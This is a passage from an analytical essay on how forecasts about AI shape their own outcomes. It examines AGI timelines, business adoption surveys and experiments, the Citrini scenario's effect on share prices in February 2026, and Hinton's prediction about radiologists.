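A missed date makes people less willing to believe the next forecast, so that forecast has less influence on every audience. Forecasts can lose credibility even before their dates arrive, as when Krishnan called imminent AGI effectively disproved before any of the 2027 dates had passed. Giving a most likely year instead of a full range makes this loss of credibility more likely, because readers remember only the year.

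Redwood Research reads Anthropic's prediction as roughly a 50 per cent chance. Well-calibrated forecasts at 50 per cent fail half the time, so one failure is weak evidence against the forecaster. Redwood Research still insists that the people who made the prediction should admit it if they turn out to be wrong in 2027, and change their views. Otherwise they could keep announcing indefinitely that AGI is two years away, and keep getting money from investors each time.

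The size of the error matters too. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't happened, and considered the share of code a poor measure of useful output anyway. A year later, AI had reached that share at Anthropic, according to a company securities filing reported in Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026). Amodei was wrong about the date, but anyone who concluded from the miss that AI would not write most of the code made a larger error.

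If AGI doesn't arrive by the forecast dates, support for safety rules may fall more than investment in AI. Investors can look at AI companies' sales and keep investing even if they stop believing in AGI by 2027. A government considering safety rules for systems that don't exist yet has little except forecasts to go on. If 2027 passes without AGI, officials may give less weight to the next warning while companies continue to develop AI.

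## Forecasts of business adoption of AI

A business can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon, without waiting for a chip plant or a power line to be built. The executives who read forecasts of AI adoption are often the ones who approve the purchase. Suppose a consultancy predicts that half of all companies will use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) next year. If enough of its clients respond by buying agents so they don't fall behind, the prediction will come true.

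This makes adoption a strong candidate for a self-fulfilling forecast, but much depends on what "adoption" means. It could mean that a firm has paid for a licence, that its staff have used AI in the past fortnight, or that the firm earns more because of AI. Forecasts of licence purchases are more likely to be self-fulfilling than forecasts of higher earnings, because executives can simply decide to buy a licence.

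### How a forecast leads to purchases

Fear of falling behind rivals is the best-studied step. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, tested it on 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries at the end of 2025. Each firm estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI, and most guessed too low. A random half then saw the true shares for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy combined. These firms planned to put 10.13 per cent of their next year's investment into AI, against 8.33 per cent for the rest. Only beliefs about domestic rivals had a clear effect. For each percentage-point increase in the share of domestic rivals it expected to invest in AI, a firm planned to put another 0.57 percentage points of its own investment into AI.

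That figure relates a share of firms to a share of a budget, so it isn't a slope of R. The researchers gave firms facts about the present instead of a forecast. But those facts changed what firms expected their rivals to do next, and a published adoption forecast would have its effect by changing the same expectation.

In an experiment reported in *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told half of about 3,000 firms in Italy what share of their competitors used AI or robots. The share of firms planning to adopt robots rose by 6.7 percentage points from 38 per cent. The share planning to adopt AI didn't change significantly, although the researchers couldn't rule out a modest effect. About half of the firms already intended to adopt AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. The figure firms saw also combined AI and robots, so they didn't learn how many rivals used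 AI.

Both experiments measured plans. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) told German firms about documented productivity gains from AI and about adoption in their industry, then followed them over time. When the respondent had a lot of decision-making authority, the firm was more likely to have adopted AI a year later. So information can change what firms do if it reaches someone who can act on it.

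Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 per cent of firms would adopt a tool if they expected no rival to do so, and that each point of expected adoption by rivals adds half a point to actual adoption. If every firm heard and fully believed a forecast of ŷ per cent, actual adoption, R(ŷ), would be 15 + 0.5ŷ per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would lead to 40 per cent adoption, and a forecast of 30 per cent would come true. Suppose instead that only half of the firms hear the forecast, and that they give it a third of the weight in their own estimates, which is about the weight Baumann and colleagues found for the figures they supplied. The slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.08, so a single forecast has little effect even though firms readily copy their rivals.

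Forecasts can also give managers a reason to spend. In an interview for *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, a head of purchasing at a drug company wondered how to justify an AI tool to the chief executive if it wouldn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs. An analyst's forecast that most competitors will soon have such a tool is one possible justification. Another buyer received so many offers every day that the company relied on recommendations from its peers. Managers who can't measure a product's value themselves have more reason to follow other people's expectations.

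Software suppliers read the same forecasts. In August 2025 the consultancy Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40 per cent of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5 per cent. Suppliers can bring this about largely by themselves, because they decide what goes into their products, and customers may receive an agent with the next update whether or not they wanted one. (The words "up to" also make the forecast hard to fail from below.)

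Stock options trading is a precedent for building a prediction into the tools people use. *How and Why Theories Matter* (Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton, 2009) describes how the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options at first fitted market prices badly. The fit improved after traders received sheets of prices calculated with the formula and exchange software included it. It worsened again after the stock market crash of October 1987, so even daily use by traders didn't make market prices fully follow the formula.

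Over several years, early purchases of AI can make later ones more worthwhile. Suppliers use the revenue and their customers' complaints to improve their products, and more workers and consultants learn to use those products. MIT NANDA found that projects with outside partners succeeded about twice as often as those that companies built alone. The partners' experience with earlier customers may be one reason, though companies may also have kept their hardest projects in-house.

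Forecasts make some buyers less likely to adopt AI. A forecast that agents will be much better and cheaper next year gives a company more reason to wait. Adopting is also less profitable if rivals use their savings to compete harder. In Menkhoff's experiment, firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it. These reactions reduce the slope, but the experiments suggest that imitation usually outweighs them.

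### The experiment with German tax advisers

Tax advisers who run their own firms decide on both technology and staff. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed them between November 2024 and April 2025, using more than 80,000 email addresses from Germany's official register. The final sample had 1,736 respondents from active, independent firms. The median firm had nine employees.

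Respondents first estimated what share of the core tasks in each of four occupations a computer could already perform. A randomly chosen quarter, the control group, then saw only their own answers. The others saw an animated chart comparing their answers with estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. One group saw the estimates for the two lower-skilled occupations (100 per cent for tax clerks and 80 per cent for certified tax assistants), and another saw those for the two higher-skilled ones (62 per cent for tax advisers and 57 per cent for auditors). A third group saw all four estimates. Everyone then gave new estimates and answered questions about their plans.

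Before they saw the chart, about nine in ten or more had guessed below the institute's figure for each occupation. For clerks they could hardly have done otherwise, since nobody can guess above 100 per cent. Seeing all four figures raised the average estimate by 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.1 for advisers and 9.3 for auditors. Brüll and colleagues then calculated how a change in belief of this size affected the firms' plans:

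| Outcome | Average without the information | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | not significant |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | not significant |
| Plans to adopt AI | 71.2% | +9.4 |
| Plans for staff training | 76% | about +5 |
| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 |

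The employers thus saw automation as a reason to buy technology and train people, and expected to keep most of the gain. Among types of training, technical courses and certifications showed a significant increase of 1.7 points. More employers also expected that writing instructions for AI systems and working with legal software would become relevant tasks.

Brüll and colleagues checked some of these answers against behaviour. They linked the firms to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no effect on vacancies between April and August 2025. They also offered a link about AI tools for tax work to respondents who hadn't heard of any. The information raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, from 81 per cent. Clicking a link is much easier than installing a system, so the rise of 9.4 points in adoption plans may overstate what the firms went on to do.

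German tax advice is also an unusual industry. There were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so few employers wanted to dismiss any. A government schedule sets many fees, so a firm that works faster can earn more mainly by serving more clients. Some respondents added that clients want a person to explain things or to sort a box of the year's receipts. An industry with flexible prices and plenty of applicants might cut jobs sooner.

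The experiment measured changes in employers' beliefs and actions, but not how many employers a forecast reaches. The figures described what computers could already do, and employers might trust a forecast less. Still, if the results carry over, a forecast of widespread automation clearly increases employers' plans to adopt AI and has little immediate effect on their hiring. Workers and voters may react quite differently.

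### Promises and the hype cycle

Technology companies also make promises to attract customers. The sociology of expectations studies how such promises win money and allies. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* that expectations guide research, attract investment and give people roles in a project before it has produced anything. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip had already described how a promise becomes a requirement. Once enough funders and companies accept a promise, its promoters must deliver, and anyone who stays out has to explain why.

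The market for AI agents shows a side effect of this. In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents sold real ones, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Many of the rest had relabelled older chatbots and assistants, which Gartner called "agent washing". Suppliers had accepted that they needed to sell an agent, and relabelling a product was the cheapest way to do so. If buyers also relabel older tools as agents in their annual reports, adoption can appear to rise while their work stays the same.

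Promises that attract money too early can also cause disappointment. Gartner has illustrated this process since 1995 with its hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time. Excitement about a new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", then falls into a "trough of disillusionment" when early projects disappoint. The surviving suppliers improve their products, and expectations recover gradually until the technology is in ordinary use, the "plateau of productivity".

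Researchers who looked for this pattern have mostly found that it isn't a general rule. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) used Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies in how technologies moved along the curve. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the more than 200 entries in the hype cycles for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved fairly predictably from start to finish, while more than 50 appeared for a single year. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that the patterns varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors.

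Excitement and disappointment about new technologies are real, but Gartner's hype cycle curve is a poor guide to when they will come or whether a recovery will follow. Failed technologies tend to drop off the chart, which makes recovery look more common than it is. The vertical axis also has no unit. In 2025 Gartner placed generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment", and business use then rose by about 40% in a year. Gartner can reply that the curve shows expectations, which may fall while use grows.

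Publishing the curve might affect purchases, because buyers who see a technology in the trough may postpone buying it. Others may continue a struggling project because the curve rises again after the trough. No study cited here measures either reaction.

### Two discouraging publications from 2025

MIT NANDA's report drew far more attention than most research on business software because it claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, despite investing $30–40 billion. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, reported the figure to Fortune's readers as 95 per cent of pilot projects failing.

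The researchers used interviews, surveys and an analysis of 300 publicly known AI projects. They asked people at 52 organisations about obstacles. They found that 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated a tool designed for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one into production. By those figures, a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to production, which would make the failure rate among pilots 75 per cent.

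For a pilot to count as a success, users or executives also had to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little time didn't qualify, though its return wasn't zero. General chatbots did much better, with about 83 per cent of pilots leading to implementation. MIT NANDA acknowledged that its figures came from individual interviews instead of company accounts and called them "directionally accurate".

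Critics soon noticed that the evidence fell short of the headline. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read the report several times without finding the source of the 95 per cent figure. He called on the project to release its full data or retract the report. Project NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommended agents that remember and learn to remedy failed projects.

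Shares in several AI companies fell the week the press covered the figure, and some newspapers partly blamed the report. But Sam Altman had just said that investors were overexcited about AI, so it is unclear how much the report contributed to the fall.

The claim about returns looks exaggerated in late 2026, though large gains do seem to have been rare. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. That share is close to MIT NANDA's figure, but it measures something different and covers years in which many of these firms had barely started using AI. The same executives still expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

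In June 2025, two months before its prediction about agents in applications, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Outsourcing Today's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled* mentions a January 2025 poll that asked 3,412 people at a Gartner webinar how much their organisations had invested in agents. The poll could show that many projects were at an early stage, but not how many would be cancelled.

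The two Gartner forecasts are compatible, because software companies can add agents to their products while customers abandon their own projects. Readers can raise or lower the cancellation rate. A finance director who expects 40 per cent of such projects to fail may end a struggling one sooner, which helps the forecast come true. A manager who follows Gartner's advice to choose projects carefully may start fewer bad ones, so fewer need cancelling.

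The forecast has a year left to run, so its outcome is not yet known. Checking it will require counting the projects that companies started and cancelled, and agreeing on how to classify those they merged, renamed or quietly stopped using. Growth in business use doesn't refute the forecast. If companies start twice as many projects and cancel 40 per cent of them, 20 per cent more projects survive than if they had started the original number and cancelled none.

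### Forecasts compared with measured use

The most useful official measure is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The share jumped to about 18 per cent, largely because of the new wording, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

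Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses Census data to show that AI use, as measured by the broader question, rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) reports average use of about 41 per cent across six recent surveys for businesses with at least 250 employees. An executive order has since made the Bureau change the question again. From 19 October it asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI, which may make later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

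Other measures are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, using figures from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Part of the gap comes from counting tiny firms and large ones equally. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census researchers found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. A forecast that half of businesses will use AI could therefore be right according to one survey and far off according to another.

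The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, so their expectations can be compared fairly with what happened. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. TechInformed gives their figures. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 per cent. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in the first half of 2025, when about 9 per cent had planned to use AI.

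These businesses were describing their own plans, which makes their answers closer to Grunberg and Modigliani's private predictions than to a consultancy's public forecast. A manager who has already chosen a supplier can predict adoption accurately without influencing anyone else. The match shows that businesses in aggregate generally carry out their plans, which makes the experiments on plans more informative, but not how much published forecasts shaped those plans.

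### Licences and productive use

A company's spending on AI can understate or overstate how much its staff use it. MIT NANDA found that only 40 per cent of companies had bought a chatbot subscription, while workers at more than 90 per cent regularly used personal accounts for work. A company can also pay for thousands of licences that its staff rarely use. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

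Expectations about AI can lead a company to buy a tool, but for the tool to be useful, it has to do the job well enough, staff have to learn when to trust it, and the company often has to reorganise work around it. A lawyer told MIT NANDA that her firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafts because the results were better.

Expectations still help with some of these steps. A firm that believes in AI will pay for training, as the German tax advisers planned to, and will give a project more than a few months to work. Where the technology is good enough, the extra time may decide whether the project succeeds. *Mind the Gap*, a study of adoption in Europe and the United States, reports meaningful time savings for many workers and faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the faster growth,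 and well-run industries may simply adopt new tools sooner.

The slope for purchases one or two years ahead is therefore probably substantial, perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 for a consensus among many forecasters and much less for any single report. That range is a judgement, because the experiments measured only parts of the chain. The slope for productive use over the same period is probably below 0.1. It may rise later as products and skills improve, but if the tools disappoint, companies can cancel their subscriptions almost as quickly as they bought them.

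## The Citrini essay and the stock market in February 2026

Investors can sell shares within seconds of reading a forecast, much faster than a company can buy software or build a factory. In February 2026, some seem to have sold because of a fictional memo dated June 2028. The investment research firm Citrini Research published the memo, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah, on the newsletter site Substack on Sunday 22 February. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from a peak in October 2026. Share prices fell on Monday 23 February 2026.

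Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises how the crisis in the essay unfolds. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Workers who used to earn high salaries cut their spending and stop paying their mortgages. Software companies owned by private equity firms default on their loans because customers now build their own software. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary consumers. Citrini called this "Ghost GDP".

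### What fell on 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent on Monday to close at 6,837.75, according to Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026). Financial shares fell 3.3 per cent and software shares fell 4.3 per cent (RTHK, 2026). The figures for individual companies below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), except DoorDash's, which comes from Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*.

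| Company | Fall | Other news that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language used mainly on IBM computers |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | 9.8% | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws in code |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Blue Owl, a lender to software companies, had restricted withdrawals the week before |
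| Capital One (credit cards) | 8.8% | None specific to the company |
| American Express (credit cards) | 7.2% | None specific to the company |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | at least 6% | None specific to the company |

Journalists disagreed about what caused the selling. TheStreet Pro called the essay the primary reason. Choe, writing for the Associated Press, put tariffs first and didn't mention Citrini. President Trump had announced on Saturday that a new tariff on imports would be 15 per cent instead of 10, and the European Union was reportedly pausing approval of its trade deal with the United States.

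The timing doesn't show whether the essay caused the selling. Markets were closed when it appeared, so nobody could measure how prices moved in the minutes after publication. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged on Monday and briefly rose before software and financial shares dropped. The essay may have taken a few hours to reach enough investors, or other news may have set off the selling.

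The falls in credit card companies' share prices are better evidence. Briefing.com attributed them to fears that AI could reduce spending by high earners, a main step in Citrini's story. Citrini had also described AI agents avoiding card fees and new apps taking customers from DoorDash. The essay therefore probably lowered the share prices of a few companies it named by several per cent. IBM's shares fell much further, but Anthropic's announcement was a more obvious cause.

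Investors were also worried about AI before they read the essay. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent as they sold companies that might lose out to AI. It closed at 6,832.76, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop sharply as investors hunt for companies* (2026), slightly lower than on the Monday after the essay. Five days before Citrini published, Flight (2026) wrote in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that fears of AI displacing existing businesses were already driving markets. Because the market was already nervous, the essay's effect is hard to separate, as is the effect of MIT NANDA's report on the fall in AI shares that followed it.

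### Citadel Securities' reply

On Tuesday 24 February, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its employee Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight began with current data showing that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. These figures are evidence that a crisis had not already begun, but they provide little evidence about whether one would occur in 2028.

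The argument about costs concerns a later period. Citadel Securities (2026) pointed out that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies now use. That demand would raise the price of computing power, and employers would stop replacing people in any task where AI cost more. The shortages of chips and electricity support this argument for the next year or two, but new factories and more efficient models could later lower the cost again.

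Flight's main objection was to Ghost GDP. Consumers, businesses, governments and foreign buyers together buy everything an economy produces, so if output rises while consumers spend less, one of the others must spend more. Total demand could collapse only if the owners of AI left their profits idle, and Flight thought they would spend or invest much of the money. Governments would probably also support people who lost their jobs.

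If this argument is right, total spending can fall only so far while output rises, but nobody is guaranteed a job or a pay rise. Lichtenberg reports that some commentators saw a more plausible version of Citrini's scenario in the "Engels' pause". This is the economist Robert Allen's name for a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Something similar could happen with AI, but profits would then probably rise, so the pause is a better precedent for Citrini's account of workers than for a 38 per cent fall in share prices.

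### How prices moved later

Markets recovered a little on Tuesday. *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street* credits the recovery to new Anthropic products that worked with existing software, which helped some software shares. Citadel Securities published its reply the same day, so the reply's effect is as hard to isolate as the essay's.

The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October. It then lost more than 11 per cent in six weeks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026) and partly recovered. On 4 December it closed at 7,297.07 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026), about 7 per cent higher than on the day after the essay came out.

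Citrini had also put the market's peak in October 2026, but the actual decline had almost the opposite cause. In Citrini's story, AI works so well that it destroys the incomes of its customers' customers, whereas in the autumn investors doubted that AI companies would earn enough to justify their spending. Even if share prices eventually fall by 38 per cent, that alone would be weak evidence for Citrini's theory.

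IBM's shares fell 25 per cent in one day in July, more than in February and the most in the company's history, after it announced revenue growth of 1 per cent when analysts had expected 5. *Why IBM just suffered its worst stock crash of all time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as apparent confirmation of the earlier fears about AI and software, though IBM's chief executive said the company had executed poorly. Either way, the disappointing revenue came from customers' decisions, over which investors who sold IBM shares in February had little influence.

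Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from about 4.3 per cent when Citadel Securities replied. The decrease is less encouraging than it looks, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and people left the workforce. Still, the rate is far below the 10.2 per cent in the essay's scenario, which is set a year and a half later.

### From share prices to jobs

Readers can affect Citrini's two headline figures in very different ways. Share prices depend on what investors will pay, so investors who believe a crash is coming can cause one by selling. They have no reason to wait until 2028, because they want to sell before prices fall.

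By a rough calculation, Monday's 1.0 per cent fall corresponds to investors raising their probability of the crash by less than four percentage points. Citrini put the October peak near 8,000, and a 38 per cent drop from there leaves the index at about 5,000, which is 28 per cent below its level on the Friday before publication. If investors otherwise considered Friday's price correct, each percentage point they added to the probability of the crash would lower the price by about 0.28 per cent.

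Compared with a forecast of no change, the slope for the S&P 500 was therefore about 0.04 even if the essay caused the entire fall. The true figure is probably lower, given tariffs and other news. If every investor had been certain that Citrini was right, the index would have dropped by about 28 per cent at once, and the slope would have been close to 1. Investors could have caused that drop, but few believed the forecast strongly enough.

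A fall in share prices caused only by belief also tends to reverse. A company doesn't have to pay out money when one investor sells its shares to another, as a bank does when depositors withdraw their savings in a run. If the company's profits hold up, the lower price attracts buyers. Forced selling by investors who have borrowed heavily can delay the recovery, as happened with Aschenbrenner's fund in July.

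Mass unemployment from AI requires AI that can do people's jobs and employers who decide to replace workers with it. A day's trading hardly affects either, though share prices can influence employment indirectly, mainly through household wealth and the cost of raising money.

People whose investments lose value tend to spend less, and businesses that sell less hire fewer workers. The Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei estimated that a 10 per cent fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would reduce American economic growth by about 0.5 percentage points, including the effect on business investment. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the estimate two days after the essay appeared. By a common rule of thumb, each percentage point of lost growth adds about half a point to the unemployment rate.

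| Lasting fall in share prices | Lost economic growth | Added unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.025 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 38% | 1.9 points | about 1 point |

In Citrini's scenario, unemployment rises by about six points. Even the full crash would cause only a sixth of that rise, unless it also made banks fail, which this simple extrapolation leaves out. If the essay had caused a lasting 1 per cent fall in share prices, the slope for unemployment would be about 0.004, a tenth of the slope for share prices. The actual fall didn't last, so the true slope for unemployment through share prices is smaller.

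A forecast could cause job losses more directly through loans. A software company whose loan is due usually needs a new loan to repay it. If lenders have read that AI will ruin such companies, they may refuse, and the company may default and lay off its staff even though its customers would have stayed. This is similar to Merton's example of a bank that fails because its depositors believe it will. Blue Owl restricted withdrawals before the essay was published, so the essay can't have caused the restrictions, but they show that this part of the market was already under strain.

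Other reactions make the forecast less likely to come true. On the day shares fell, investors bought government bonds, and the interest rate on ten-year bonds dropped from 4.08 to 4.03 per cent, which makes borrowing slightly cheaper. A deeper fall that spread to AI companies would make data centres harder to finance and slow the development of the AI that was supposed to replace workers. Investors who took Citrini's advice to prepare might also hold fewer risky loans if a crisis came.

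Employers can also react to the essay directly, rather than to the stock market. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang responded to Citrini on X that the industry would need to adapt to shopping by AI agents. If executives automate sooner because they fear being left behind, the essay could bring some job losses forward. But when the German tax advisers planned to buy more AI, their planned dismissals did not change significantly. The essay's effect on employment in 2028 is therefore probably close to zero, even including employers' direct reactions.

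### Why a scenario worked as a forecast

Citrini called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces. Citrini added that some of the events would certainly not happen. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, told Vlastelica and Ford that the market had stayed resilient through real bad news, but that "a literal work of fiction" had now sent it into a tailspin.

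Yet Citrini also hoped to prepare readers for unlikely disasters and suggested that investors check which of their holdings relied on assumptions that might not last. An investor can follow that advice without expecting the scenario to come true. Someone who had given it a 1 per cent chance and now gives it 3 per cent has reason to sell a few shares. The essay named companies that would suffer in the scenario, such as American Express, so readers didn't have to work out which shares a general warning about AI applied to.

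Some readers may never have seen the label. Ruohang Feng, who translated the essay, mentions reports of more than 20 million views on X within about a day, and Lichtenberg warned that the story could turn into fact as it spread from phone to phone. A summary that gives only 10.2 per cent unemployment and a 38 per cent crash looks like a forecast. The exact figures probably strengthened that impression, because people rarely give invented numbers to a decimal place.

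Even investors who knew the essay's label and dismissed its story could have reason to sell before frightened readers did, just as a depositor who knows a bank is sound may withdraw money before others do. A private memo with the same arguments would give nobody that reason. Wide publicity can therefore cause selling even when belief in the story is weak, but only while investors expect others to keep selling.

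Citrini gave no probability for the scenario, so readers had to supply their own. Bettors later did so on prediction markets. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the scenario counts as having happened on those markets if at least three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028. A published probability might have calmed some readers in February. If Citrini had put the chance at 2 per cent, an investor who had feared it was 5 per cent would have had a reason to buy.

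## Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Medical students affect the outcome of a forecast much more slowly than investors do. A student who decides against radiology today reduces the number of working radiologists in five years at the earliest. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won the Turing Award, gave students a reason to decide against it. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

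Hinton's ten years have passed, and American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. He may have been wrong about the jobs, but his forecast could also have helped cause the shortage by scaring students away from the field, much as the forecast of a wheat glut led growers to plant other crops.

### Reading images and doing the job

Hinton made a forecast about reading images, but his advice made sense only if he was also forecasting that hospitals would soon need few radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that his original remark was only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient.

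The forecast about images has partly come true. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. The models do less well in hospitals. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, and most of the models Mousa describes look for one finding in one kind of image. Medical students had no influence on any of this, so their slope for image reading is close to zero.

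The implied forecast about jobs was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. In 2026, AI mostly does parts of radiologists' work. It moves urgent scans up the queue, flags possible abnormalities and drafts text. One company's software writes the conclusions of reports, which saves a radiologist nearly an hour per shift. But Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Some malpractice insurers also refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

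Even an AI that read images perfectly would leave radiologists with much of their job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching, among other things. Radiologists who work from home and mostly read scans are more exposed to automation. AI has improved quickly since Mousa collected these figures, so payment rules and liability may now protect radiologists' jobs more than the limits of the technology do.

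### From a student's choice to a shortage

If students believe the forecast, fewer train in radiology, and fewer specialists qualify some years later. Hospitals then compete for those specialists, which raises their pay. Such a forecast would be self-fulfilling in that there would be fewer working radiologists, as Hinton advised, but self-defeating in that the shortage would increase demand for each one. The shortage might also lead hospitals to buy AI sooner, which would bring the outcome closer to the forecast.

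The delay is longer than for most chip plants. American students apply for a training post in the autumn of their last year at medical school and start the following summer. Radiology training then takes five or six years. Students who applied in the autumn of 2016 qualified in 2022 or 2023, and those who entered medical school that autumn qualified in 2025 or will do so in 2026. So students' reactions could not have changed the number of specialists by 2021, the earlier of Hinton's two dates.

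High pay should eventually attract students again, since radiology pays best when others have avoided it. That makes students "hermits", like the wheat growers, but their return also takes at least five years to increase the number of radiologists.

### What students told researchers

Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee surveyed 463 medical students at 32 American schools between February and April 2020. They compared how the students ranked radiology with how they would have ranked it without the influence of AI. Ridley reports in *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* that 21.4 per cent would have ranked it first without AI, but only 17.7 per cent did. One in six of the students who would have ranked radiology first therefore did not. Ridley also applies that fraction to American medical students in general, but the drop was 3.7 percentage points of the sample, or about 17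 students.

The sample was also unusual, evidently because students interested in radiology were more likely to answer. More than a fifth of those who answered would have put radiology first, whereas only about 5 per cent of final-year students at American MD schools applied for radiology's main type of training post in 2026. The respondents also had to judge what they would have chosen in a world without AI.

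The British result looks more dramatic. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports 484 responses from 19 of the country's 34 medical schools. Of these students, 49 per cent said they were less likely to consider radiology because of AI, while 27 per cent disagreed. The 49 per cent may include students who never wanted to be radiologists, since they could also truthfully say that AI made the career less likely. The 45 students who had received some teaching on AI were more willing to consider radiology, perhaps because they understood AI's limits, or because students who already liked radiology had sought out the teaching.

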